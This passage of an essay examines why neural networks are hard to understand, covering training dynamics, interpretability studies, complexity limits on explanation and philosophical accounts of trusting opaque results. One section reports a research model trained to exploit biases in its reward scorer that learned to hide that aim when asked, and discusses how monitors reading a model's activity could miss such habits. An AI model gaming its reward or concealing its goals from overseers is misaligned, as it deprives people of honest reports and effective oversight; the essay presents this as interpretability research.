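If s is √(1/n), this factor is 1/2. After 30 layers the average square has halved 30 times, and a typical signal has shrunk to about 1/33,000 of its original size, which leaves the network very little to learn from. If s is √(2/n), the factor is 1 and the signals keep their size. He and colleagues chose their distribution by a calculation of this kind. The sensitivity remains, but people who know the formula can predict its effect and avoid it.

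The next property is feedback, in which each weight's adjustment depends on the values of all the others and affects their adjustments in turn. Nobody can therefore tell which way a weight will move by looking at that weight alone. For example, suppose a network with weights a and b outputs a × b, the desired output is 4, and training reduces the squared error with a step size of 0.05. The slope of the error for a is 2(ab − 4)b. If a and b are both 1, the slope is −6 and a rises to 1.3. If a is 1 but b is 5, the slope is 10 and a falls to 0.5.

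Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be why no one has a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks change, but feedback doesn't always prevent a theory. In this example the slope for b is 2(ab − 4)a, so with very small steps a² and b² change at the same rate, and a² − b² stays constant. If a and b both start at 1, they stay equal and must end at 2. If they start at 1 and 5, a² − b² stays at −24, and they end at about 0.81 and 4.96. An observer can therefore work out the final weights without running the training, and can learn something about the starting weights from the final ones. A large network is much more complicated, so feedback may well make a theory harder to find there, but the example shows that feedback can't be the full explanation.

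Without a theory, researchers have to experiment. Stein and Raidl, citing Herrmann and colleagues, list difficulties with this, including experiments that favour the result researchers hope for, too much attention to performance, vague concepts, and statistical tests whose assumptions rarely hold. Some published results have failed to replicate. But most of these difficulties are faults in how people study networks. Better experiments would reduce them without changing the networks, so this part of the opacity is observer-based.

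The remaining property is dependence on the training data, including their order. In 2009, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles, starting with simple versions such as squares and circles. Its success with new images depended on when they switched to the harder shapes. In 2017, Koh and Liang flipped a network's answers for 16 of 30 test images by altering a single training image so slightly that people couldn't see the change. Stein and Raidl point out that nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the image, but Koh and Liang found the alteration with a method for calculating how much each training image influences the network's answers. Stein and Raidl say they know of no studies that would settle whether dependence on data also prevents general explanations of learning.

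Their evidence supports the claim that full access is not enough for understanding. It gives much less support to their further claim that learning opacity is not a matter of cognitive limitation, because they define pragmatic understanding by what a scientist can foresee without exact calculation, and that varies with the scientist. For example, someone who knows the formula for the spread of the weights can foresee a failure that surprises someone who doesn't know it.

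Even if nobody can remove a source of opacity, it also doesn't follow that the opacity is irreducible, because people may still be able to remove the opacity itself. For example, anyone can look up when the next tide is due, though nobody can stop the tides. Stein and Raidl seem to allow for this. They suspect that reducing opacity except by building interpretable systems from the outset "might be a pipe dream", but they also suggest looking for a coarser level at which to describe training, as scientists do with other complex systems.

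## How much of a neural network inspection can recover

Grokking, one of the surprises that led Stein and Raidl to doubt how well anyone understands training, also led to one of the most complete explanations of a trained network so far. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that had suddenly become good at new examples and worked out from its weights the algorithm it had learned. This kind of work, called interpretability research, tries to explain a trained network by examining its internal parts and activity. It is a good test of the claim that expertise can't remove this kind of opacity, because the network stays the same while the observers' methods improve.

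### A network that adds by turning

The network's task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, so the answer is 17. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind today's language models, with 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the other pairs until it had gone through the training pairs about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on the other pairs then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

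The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. In one part of its calculation, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way around the circle, or 44.6°. If we ignore whole turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°, where 17 is.

The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles, and combines them with an identity from school trigonometry:

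cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B.

Here that gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar identity gives the sine.

Each possible answer then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between its own position and the position of the sum. The right answer scores 1, the maximum. But 9 is at 41.4°, only 3.2° away, and scores 0.998, so a small inaccuracy could make it win. The network also does the calculation with four other turns, of 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts in 113, and adds up the scores. The table compares three possible answers to 50 + 80, counting all five turns equally. (The trained network counts some more than others.)

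| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The answer 9 nearly ties at two of the five turns and falls far behind at another. With equal counting, no wrong answer ever totals more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A formula made of the five cosine waves accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the error on new pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula left out was mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network made it no better than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

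The researchers could then explain the grokking. They tracked how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well it would do without them. Both measures changed gradually, long before the accuracy on new pairs jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then slowly built up the circle algorithm alongside the memorised answers. The jump came at the end, after a part of the training procedure that shrinks weights had removed the memorised answers.

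No one programmed this algorithm into the network or chose its weights, yet people now know what the network computes and how. In Creel's terms, the network is now functionally transparent and largely structurally transparent too. This is strong evidence against any general claim that opacity produced by training is beyond human expertise.

It was also a favourable case because mathematicians have used sines and cosines to analyse repeating patterns for two centuries, so the observers already had the concepts they needed to understand the network's representation. The account doesn't automatically apply to other networks either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that different training settings lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for this same task. One simpler type of network used every available frequency,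 which for 113 would be 56 instead of five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims a comprehensive explanation of how such frequencies emerge from random starting weights, for networks with two fully connected layers. It took about three more years of work to get that far with a task as simple as clock arithmetic.

### Tracing steps in a language model

A language model has no single task whose answer observers can write as a formula. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular words in response to particular prompts.

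Each unit in a neural network typically does several unrelated jobs, so a team at Anthropic trained a second, "replacement" model to imitate much of the original model's activity with 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the end of a rhyme. For a given prompt, the team drew a graph of which features influenced which others, removed the minor features, and grouped the rest by hand. The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested its predictions by changing the original model's activity.

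One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph showed activity for Dallas leading to activity for Texas, which combined with activity for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because memorising a similar sentence would not explain the change to Sacramento. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

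Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Two gaps come from the method itself. The replacement model never matches the original exactly, and the graph includes the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model's attention draws information from, without explaining why it draws on those words.

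The figure of a quarter is an informal estimate for one model, and "satisfying" is the team's own judgement. The estimate is still useful because researchers seldom say how often their methods fail. Failures in the other three quarters aren't evidence that anything about the model is beyond understanding, since most of the known gaps come from the tool. Human labour is another limit. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes interpreting such features as "bottlenecked by manual analysis" and proposes a way to automate part of it. Its author tested the method on two graphs about capital cities.

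### Words that a model is disposed to produce

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a more recent method from Anthropic that does not use a replacement model. They looked for activity that disposes a model to produce a certain word, immediately or later. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity would affect the model's later output, and averaged this over 1,000 varied texts to separate a general disposition to produce a word from effects specific to one text. This gave them a direction in the layer's activity for every word in the model's vocabulary. An observer can compare the activity at any point with these directions and get a ranked list of words.

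Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high on the list in the middle layers. Replacing the spider component of the activity with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list in the right order, before the answer 49.

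On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swaps like the one from spider to ant produced the intended new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active at any one point, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. Yet this small part has a disproportionate effect on the network's answers. In a test with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues identified the activity representing the intermediate step without using word directions, then split it into the part along those directions and the rest. Swapping the first part changed the answer as intended 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so 28 per cent of the time, and only 6 per cent when the team also prevented it from affecting the word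 directions later on.

It is hard to say from these percentages what fraction of a model people now understand. If an observer can read 10 per cent of the activity, it doesn't follow that 90 per cent of the explanation is missing, since some of the rest may be irrelevant to her question. But much of what the model does doesn't depend on the readable part. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the readable activity while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named the wrong language and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This method therefore doesn't capture whatever keeps the Spanish fluent. Suppressing the strongest word directions badly damaged the model's answers to questions with several steps but left most of its ordinary text prediction intact.

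Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The method finds only concepts that have a one-word name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected. Some lists make no sense, and the team hasn't determined how often this happens. The method finds almost nothing in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether the model has no such content there or the method can't detect it. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the readable part.

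Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. The company did invite outside comment, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. In their part of the commentary, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that earlier Anthropic research found that when a language model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it got the result. Reading what a model is disposed to say therefore does not necessarily show how it works.

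The restriction to concepts with one-word names is partly a limit of the tool, which Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend to phrases. Nobody knows how much of a language model's activity represents things that people have no word or phrase for.

### The cost of computing an explanation

Experiments can show that present tools fail, but not whether better ones would succeed. Some computer scientists have tried to prove limits instead by asking how much computation an explanation requires. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies programs that take a list of yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no decision. One explanation of such a decision is a *sufficient reason*, a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the values of the other features. A smaller set is more informative, so the paper examines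 how hard it is to tell whether a decision has one with at most k features.

For a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, it is easy to find the smallest set of conditions that guarantees a decision. Suppose a bank's perceptron gives five conditions the weights 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and approves a loan if the weights of the conditions the applicant meets add up to at least 7. An applicant who meets all five scores 13. The two largest weights add up to 9, so those two conditions are a sufficient reason for the approval, and no single condition would be enough. Taking the largest weights first always gives the smallest set, with a small adjustment if some weights are negative.

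This method fails when a network has hidden layers. In the small network worked out by hand earlier, suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. If the weight v is −1, the network checks whether at least one input is 1, so x₁ = 1 is a sufficient reason for the output. If v is −2, it checks whether exactly one input is 1, so only the values of both inputs together are sufficient. The input weights are the same in both versions, so an observer can't tell from them which features settle the decision.

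Suppose a larger network has 100 binary features and the observer is looking for a sufficient reason with ten. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten. To check just one of them by trial, she would have to run the network on every combination of values for the other 90 features, which is about 10²⁷ runs.

Clever methods can sometimes avoid such searches. Barceló and colleagues prove how far this is possible in general for perceptrons, networks with hidden layers, and decision diagrams. Decision diagrams test one feature at a time and never test the same feature twice on the way to a decision.

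| Model | Is this particular set sufficient? | Is there a sufficient set with at most k features? |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Feasible | Feasible |
| Decision diagram | Feasible | NP-complete |
| Network with hidden layers | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that someone can check with a feasible amount of computation. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a feasible method for one would give a feasible method for every problem in NP. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. For example, one combination of values for the other features that changes the decision proves that a set of features is not sufficient.

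The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions about whether some choice works against every possible reply, such as whether a chess player has a move that wins whatever her opponent does next. Here the choice is a set of features, and the replies are the combinations of values the other features can take. Such a problem is probably harder than anything in NP. Even with a device that instantly answered any NP question, an observer would still face an NP-type search.

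These results are consistent with the common opinion that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but they do not give one ranking for all purposes. Suppose the observer fixes some features and wants to know how many combinations of the rest lead to "yes". This number is easy to compute for a decision diagram, but for a perceptron the problem is as hard as for a network with hidden layers. The perceptron is therefore the easiest of the three to explain or tied for the hardest, depending on the question. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one, since most definitions refer to what people find understandable. For example, a sufficient reason with 60 features might be easy to compute but meaningless to an applicant.

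Their questions also concern single decisions, while *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach to a model's overall logic. In *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham apply complexity theory to the problem interpretability researchers actually face, which is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. Trial and error is hopeless there too, because the 512 hidden units in the network that learned to add have 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible subsets.

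### Worst cases and trained networks

Yet Nanda and colleagues did explain that network. They used a standard mathematical tool for finding repeating patterns to work out where to look, so they didn't have to try 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. This doesn't contradict the theory, which rules out only a feasible method that works for *every* network. Even that result depends on conjectures. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems have no feasible solution, but nobody has proved it.

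Explaining a network can be hard because its units can compute logical operations. In the small network, h₂ is above 0 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With v = −1, the output computes "or". A unit that calculates 1 − x computes "not". Such units can be combined into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy a complicated logical formula. Finding an input that makes this network output 1 requires solving the formula, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A method that could explain every network could therefore also solve every such formula.

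Trained networks may well be much easier to explain than the hardest possible cases. Training isn't designed to make networks hard to explain, and a useful network picks up regularities that an observer might find. A few successes support this hope, but it hasn't been proved, and a regularity can exist without being easy to find. Cryptographic results show that a network can have a property that no feasible inspection reveals, but they don't show that ordinary training produces such networks.

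An observer can also avoid some hard questions by accepting a slightly weaker answer. Instead of proving that ten features settle a decision, she could fix them and try random values for the other 90. If the decision never changed, she would have good evidence that exceptions are uncommon, though not that there are none. A few rare exceptions might not bother a loan applicant, but they would matter a lot to someone worried about deliberate attacks, because attackers look for them.

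If the conjectures are right, the hardness results mean that no observer limited to feasible computation, however skilled, can get an exact answer for every network. An ideal observer could do so by checking all the combinations. The results give little indication of whether a team can understand one particular trained network, but they are a reason not to expect a method that always works.

### Several explanations for one network

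Even if one team finds an algorithm that fits a network perfectly, another team might find a different one that also fits perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

Researchers can look for a circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network where it fits. Méloux and colleagues found that neither method led to a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit had several interpretations. With the second, different algorithms passed the usual causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could fit in different places.

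The small network that detects when exactly one input is 1 shows how this can happen. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂. On one reading, h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and the network subtracts 2 if both are. But the output can also be written as (h₁ − h₂) − h₂. Here h₁ − h₂ is 1 if at least one input is 1 and 0 otherwise, while h₂ is 1 only if both are. On this reading, the network subtracts "both" from "at least one" without counting. Both readings match the network in all four cases and at every step.

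These two algorithms describe the same arithmetic, and an observer who knows both is missing nothing. It would be odd to say that one is the true algorithm and we can't tell which. In such cases, having more than one correct description doesn't make the network opaque, just as a climate model isn't opaque because two errors that multiply each have no true share of the combined error.

A network may contain two circuits, made of different units, that can each produce a behaviour alone. Someone who found only one would wrongly predict that removing it would stop the behaviour. The usual test checks only whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour, so it doesn't reveal that there is a second. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. This would help, as it did with modular addition, where evidence from the weights, the activity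 and the removal of frequencies agreed. The networks Méloux and colleagues studied were tiny, so it is uncertain how often the problem arises in large ones, but larger networks have more room for redundant circuits.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

Interpretability researchers have been much better at showing that a mechanism exists than at ruling out others. The swap from Texas to California is convincing evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, even without an understanding of the rest of the model. To show that the model has no other route to "Austin", researchers would have to account for everything, including the error nodes.

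How much inspection can recover matters most when people are looking for something they fear. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. They found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. In one example, suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested rhyme to a poem from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. These results are a success for inspection because the model had learned to keep its aim secret when asked.

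One of the biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. But when someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate" mainly because of pathways that ran from features for herbs and cooking and did not depend on the bias features. Suppressing the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The team could see the other pathways because they had a suspicious answer to trace back. An observer who watched only the bias features would have missed most of what produced the answer.

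For similar reasons, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that their word lists are sufficient for monitoring a model. If training reinforced a harmful habit often enough, the habit might become automatic, like the fluent Spanish, and never appear on a list.

The complexity results show the same asymmetry. A single run can prove that a set of features is not sufficient for a decision, if the input keeps those features and the decision changes. If no such input exists, there may be no short proof of that. Better tools have steadily made it easier to find what a network contains, so that part of its opacity was at least partly observer-based. These tools have helped much less with claims about everything a network might do.

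An observer can test a very small network on every possible input. Anyone who doubts the account of modular addition, for example, can run all 12,769 pairs of numbers. A language model that reads only 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs, which is too many to test. Its observers have to reason from its mechanisms, and so far they know only some of them.

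## Relying on results that no one can trace

Scientists and engineers often have to decide whether to use a result before anyone understands how a system produced it. Expertise can still help them, because even if they can't follow the process, they may be able to find out how often it goes wrong or check the particular result.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, respond to a sceptical worry raised by Humphreys' definitions. They treat the epistemically relevant elements of a process as the steps of an argument for its result. To rely on that argument, someone would need access to every step and time to check them all. Humans have neither for most simulations, so they seem to have no good reason to believe the results.

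Durán and Formanek's answer, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but if a bad machine made it by luck, there is no reason to expect another. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Likewise, Durán and Formanek say, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

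Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek consider this too lenient for science, because it can't explain why scientists put so much work into testing their simulations. They add that a scientist who calls a method reliable must give reasons. Those reasons often depend on other methods. For example, Schelling's model of segregation gives untrustworthy results if the program that scatters the pieces at random is faulty, so someone has to vouch for that program too. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

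Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks how well its results match the world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. The third is a history of successes and failures, which shows what techniques have worked before. The fourth is expert knowledge, which guides the assumptions in a simulation and the range of results that scientists will accept. They think expert knowledge is weak by itself, though climate scientists have to rely on it more than others do because they have so little data for validation.

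### Two simulations of an epidemic

Durán and Formanek's main example is a 2010 study in which Ajelli and colleagues simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy with two programs. One represented individual people and a realistic network of contacts among them. The other, GLEaM, divided the population into areas around airports and treated people within each area as mixing evenly, except for differences by age. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both programs, but it affected 5 to 10 per cent more of the population in GLEaM.

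The agreement about the peak is an example of robustness. It suggests the date doesn't depend on how either program represents contacts, but it is weaker evidence if the programs could share a mistake. Suppose each has one chance in ten of getting the date badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a hundred, and they would agree only if they were wrong by about the same amount. If their errors come from a shared figure for how long people stay infectious, they could agree on a wrong date about one time in ten. Ajelli and colleagues gave both programs the same starting conditions, so the agreement can't show that those conditions were right.

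Expert knowledge explains the difference in size, which the team expected. Epidemics grow larger when people mix evenly, because people whose contacts are mostly family and classmates soon run out of new people to infect. The program that simulates individual people estimated commuting between towns with a formula from transport research. The formula's past success is some reason to trust the program's estimates, although healthy commuters may be a poor guide to how people travel during an epidemic.

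Both programs still need verification and validation. To verify either one, a scientist could set the infection rate to zero and check that nobody falls ill. To validate it, she could compare the simulated peak with records of a real epidemic. Durán and Formanek say that the programs' agreement gives good reasons to believe that they capture the actual timing of the epidemic. That seems too strong without such a comparison, because two programs can give the same wrong result for Italy.

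### When accuracy is not enough

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) presents a later version of the theory that includes machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. They concern a system's technical performance, its use of established scientific knowledge, and the debates in which scientists accept or reject its results.

He explains the need for the second type with a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to pick out criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had evidently picked up some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán denies that this justified believing that a person is a criminal.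 Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to any research on crime.

Durán's verdict is surely right, but it fits awkwardly with reliabilism. If the network had been right about 95 per cent of new faces, it would have met Goldman's standard. Durán can reject such a network only because his definition also requires the makers of a system to build and maintain it in line with the indicators. The indicators are therefore both evidence that a system usually gives true results and a further condition, which a system could fail even if it were never wrong.

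### The oracle

Alvarado imagines a civilisation that relies on boxes with blinking lights, whose origin nobody remembers. The boxes correctly predict hurricanes, epidemics and the economy, but don't show how they reach their predictions. In time, people come to think it unethical to make an important decision without them. Alvarado argues that these people are not doing science, however good the predictions are. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, hold that trust in a simulation needs empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. The people with the boxes have only a record of correct predictions.

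Alvarado argues mainly against the view that scientists are entitled to trust a simulation as long as nothing seems wrong with it. Philosophers who hold this view draw on Tyler Burge, who argued that a person may accept whatever others present as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. Burge's principle suits daily life, since children could never learn a language if they demanded evidence for every sentence. Alvarado replies that science has stricter standards. He also points out that a shortage of time can be a good reason to rely on something but is no reason to think it true.

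The comparison with human experts fails for a similar reason. A television viewer can sensibly trust a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology. The forecaster can't trust her simulation in the same way, because the viewer assumes that she or some other expert has examined the simulation. If everyone just trusted the next source along, nobody would have checked it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a related problem for research teams. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't follow, and on the usual account this requires trust in people who answer for what they do, which an AI system doesn't.

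Under Goldman's theory, the people with the boxes would be justified because the boxes are reliable. Durán and Formanek would ask them for reasons, and they could offer only the boxes' record. Computational reliabilism is therefore closer to Symons and Alvarado's position than it seems, since both value tests, sound methods and scientific knowledge. But Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator has, so it is unclear whether a long enough record could make up for the lack of all the others.

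Alvarado seems too dismissive of the record. If the boxes have predicted a thousand hurricanes correctly, that is an excellent reason to believe the next prediction. But the people don't know when the boxes might stop working. If the sea becomes warmer than it has ever been, they can't tell whether the past successes are still a reason to trust the boxes. A meteorologist who knows her model can expect its laws of motion to hold in the warmer world, but question whether the settings that modellers fitted to present-day clouds will. Knowledge of the model also matters for HadCM3's projection that the sea will rise by 0.44 metres in the period to 2100. Nobody can compare that figure with the real sea until then, so confidence in it has to come partly from knowing what is in the model.

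### Whether anyone can know that a program is reliable

If Symons and Horner are right that nobody can characterise the errors in a large program, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the program is reliable. Random tests partly help, because they can put an upper bound on the likely error rate even though they don't reveal the pattern of errors. But that bound holds only for cases like the ones tested, and it can be difficult to say which cases are alike.

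Durán reports that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded on the American market, but that only a fraction of its results in South Korea and Denmark matched the judgement of local doctors. Even if a patient in Seoul has the same kind of tumour as a patient in New York, the program may not do equally well with both. That depends on what the program relies on, which the users of an opaque program don't know. Their ignorance of how it works therefore also limits what they can know about its reliability.

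A program's use can change its reliability too. Durán discusses a network that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia and rated those with asthma as low-risk. This matched the records because hospitals had given patients with asthma more intensive care. If a hospital had used the ratings to decide whom to send home, those with asthma would have lost the care that made the ratings true. More tests on the old records would not have revealed the danger.

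Counting errors also ignores how serious they are, a point Durán credits to Humphreys. A machine that gives the correct dose of radiation in 9,999 treatments out of 10,000 has a better record than a doctor who misjudges one dose in a hundred. But the machine is still more dangerous if the doctor's errors are slight and the machine's one error is a massive overdose. Something like this happened with Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose inadequately tested software gave patients overdoses. It had no separate safety mechanism to catch the software's errors.

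A system's good general record may be weak evidence that a particular result is correct. A user who can check the result directly doesn't need the record, and the clearest examples are in mathematics.

### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of this result, called the four-colour theorem, in 1976, but no human could check the proof without a computer.

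Their strategy was to suppose that some maps need a fifth colour and to look at the smallest of them. If one of its regions had only three neighbours, a mathematician could shrink that region to a point and colour the resulting smaller map with four colours. She could then restore the region and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has. The map would not need a fifth colour, so the smallest map that does can't contain such a region. Mathematicians call an arrangement of regions *reducible* if they can rule it out in this way.

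Appel and Haken drew up a list of 1,834 larger arrangements and showed, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that every arrangement on the list is reducible. Therefore no such smallest map exists, so no map needs five colours.

Duede and Davey (2024) report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the computer ran for more than a month. They describe its task as checking that 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours, which isn't quite right. Colouring one of these arrangements by itself is easy. The hard part was showing that if a smaller map can be four-coloured, so can the full map containing the arrangement.

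In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody can read through and check the whole computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone who accepts the proof must also assume that carefully written programs reliably give true results, and only experience with machines can support that assumption. Tymoczko concluded that people do know the theorem, but only in the way they know the result of an experiment.

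Burge replied in 1998 by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning uses it without first testing her memory. Her conclusion follows from the lemma, not from a fact about her brain. In Burge's view, Appel and Haken's computer did their reasoning for them in much the same way, and they could rely on it unless they had reason to suspect a fault. Duede and Davey agree, because Appel and Haken knew both the algorithm and how the code carried it out. In Creel's terms, the program was functionally and structurally transparent, and only the run was too long for anyone to follow.

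Tymoczko and Burge disagree about what kind of knowledge the proof provides, but a bug would be equally damaging on either view. How much they have to take on trust matters more to mathematicians. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the same theorem in Coq, the proof assistant also used to verify CompCert. This proof covers both the arguments people had made by hand and the part that needed a computer.

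No person can survey Gonthier's proof either, so it still relies on Tymoczko's premise, though in a much weaker form. People have to trust Coq's small core, which has also checked many other proofs, and the machine that runs it, rather than a long argument on paper and programs written for this one theorem. They must also check that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should, but this statement is far shorter than the proof.

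### Checkable results from opaque systems

Appel and Haken understood their program, but nobody fully understands a large neural network. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has learned to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and has never made a mistake. If it identified every graph on a list as one of these, mathematicians would have strong evidence but, according to Duede and Davey, no mathematical knowledge, because they couldn't say what reasoning the network had done for them.

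The situation changes if the system produces something that people can check. In one study that Duede and Davey describe, researchers used a language model to look for large *cap sets*. These are made of lists of digits, where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A collection of such lists is a cap set if no three different lists in it add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For example, the two-digit lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. The only list that would break the rule together with 00 and 01 is 02, which isn't in the collection, and the same kind of check works for every other pair.

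For lists of eight digits, the largest known cap set had 496 members. The language model wrote programs to generate candidates, another program scored them, and the better ones went back to the model as material for new attempts. This eventually led to a cap set with 512 members. Any two lists have exactly one partner that would complete a forbidden three, so a complete check involves

512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs,

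which a short program can go through in moments. Nobody has to know why the model wrote what it did. However, the check doesn't show that 512 is the maximum. That would require a proof covering every larger collection.

Duede and Davey argue that a proof from an opaque system can provide knowledge even if it is too long for anyone to read. The system has to write the proof in a formal language so that a proof checker can go through it line by line. People understand the checker and can say what it is doing at any moment, such as confirming that step 15,435 follows from earlier steps by a standard rule. Their knowledge comes from the checker, so it doesn't matter how the system produced the proof. If the system reports that it has a proof but doesn't supply one, people can judge the claim only by the system's track record.

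Duede and Davey note that people increasingly have such systems write in a formal language like Lean's, a proof assistant similar to Coq. If a system gives only an ordinary written proof, anyone who wants to rely on it has to check the argument herself or find someone to formalise it.

Formal checking settles whether a theorem is true, but it may not help anyone understand why. It also can't settle most scientific questions, such as how far the sea will rise, because the answers depend on the world as well as on the mathematics.

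### Suggestions that scientists test independently

Scientists can also use an opaque system to decide what to investigate. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, relies on an old philosophical distinction between how people come up with a claim and how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and the dream doesn't count against the idea if her experiments support it. Duede argues that a network's opacity is equally harmless when the network only suggests hypotheses and scientists test them by other means. Opacity is a serious problem when people treat the output itself as the finding, as doctors might with a diagnosis.

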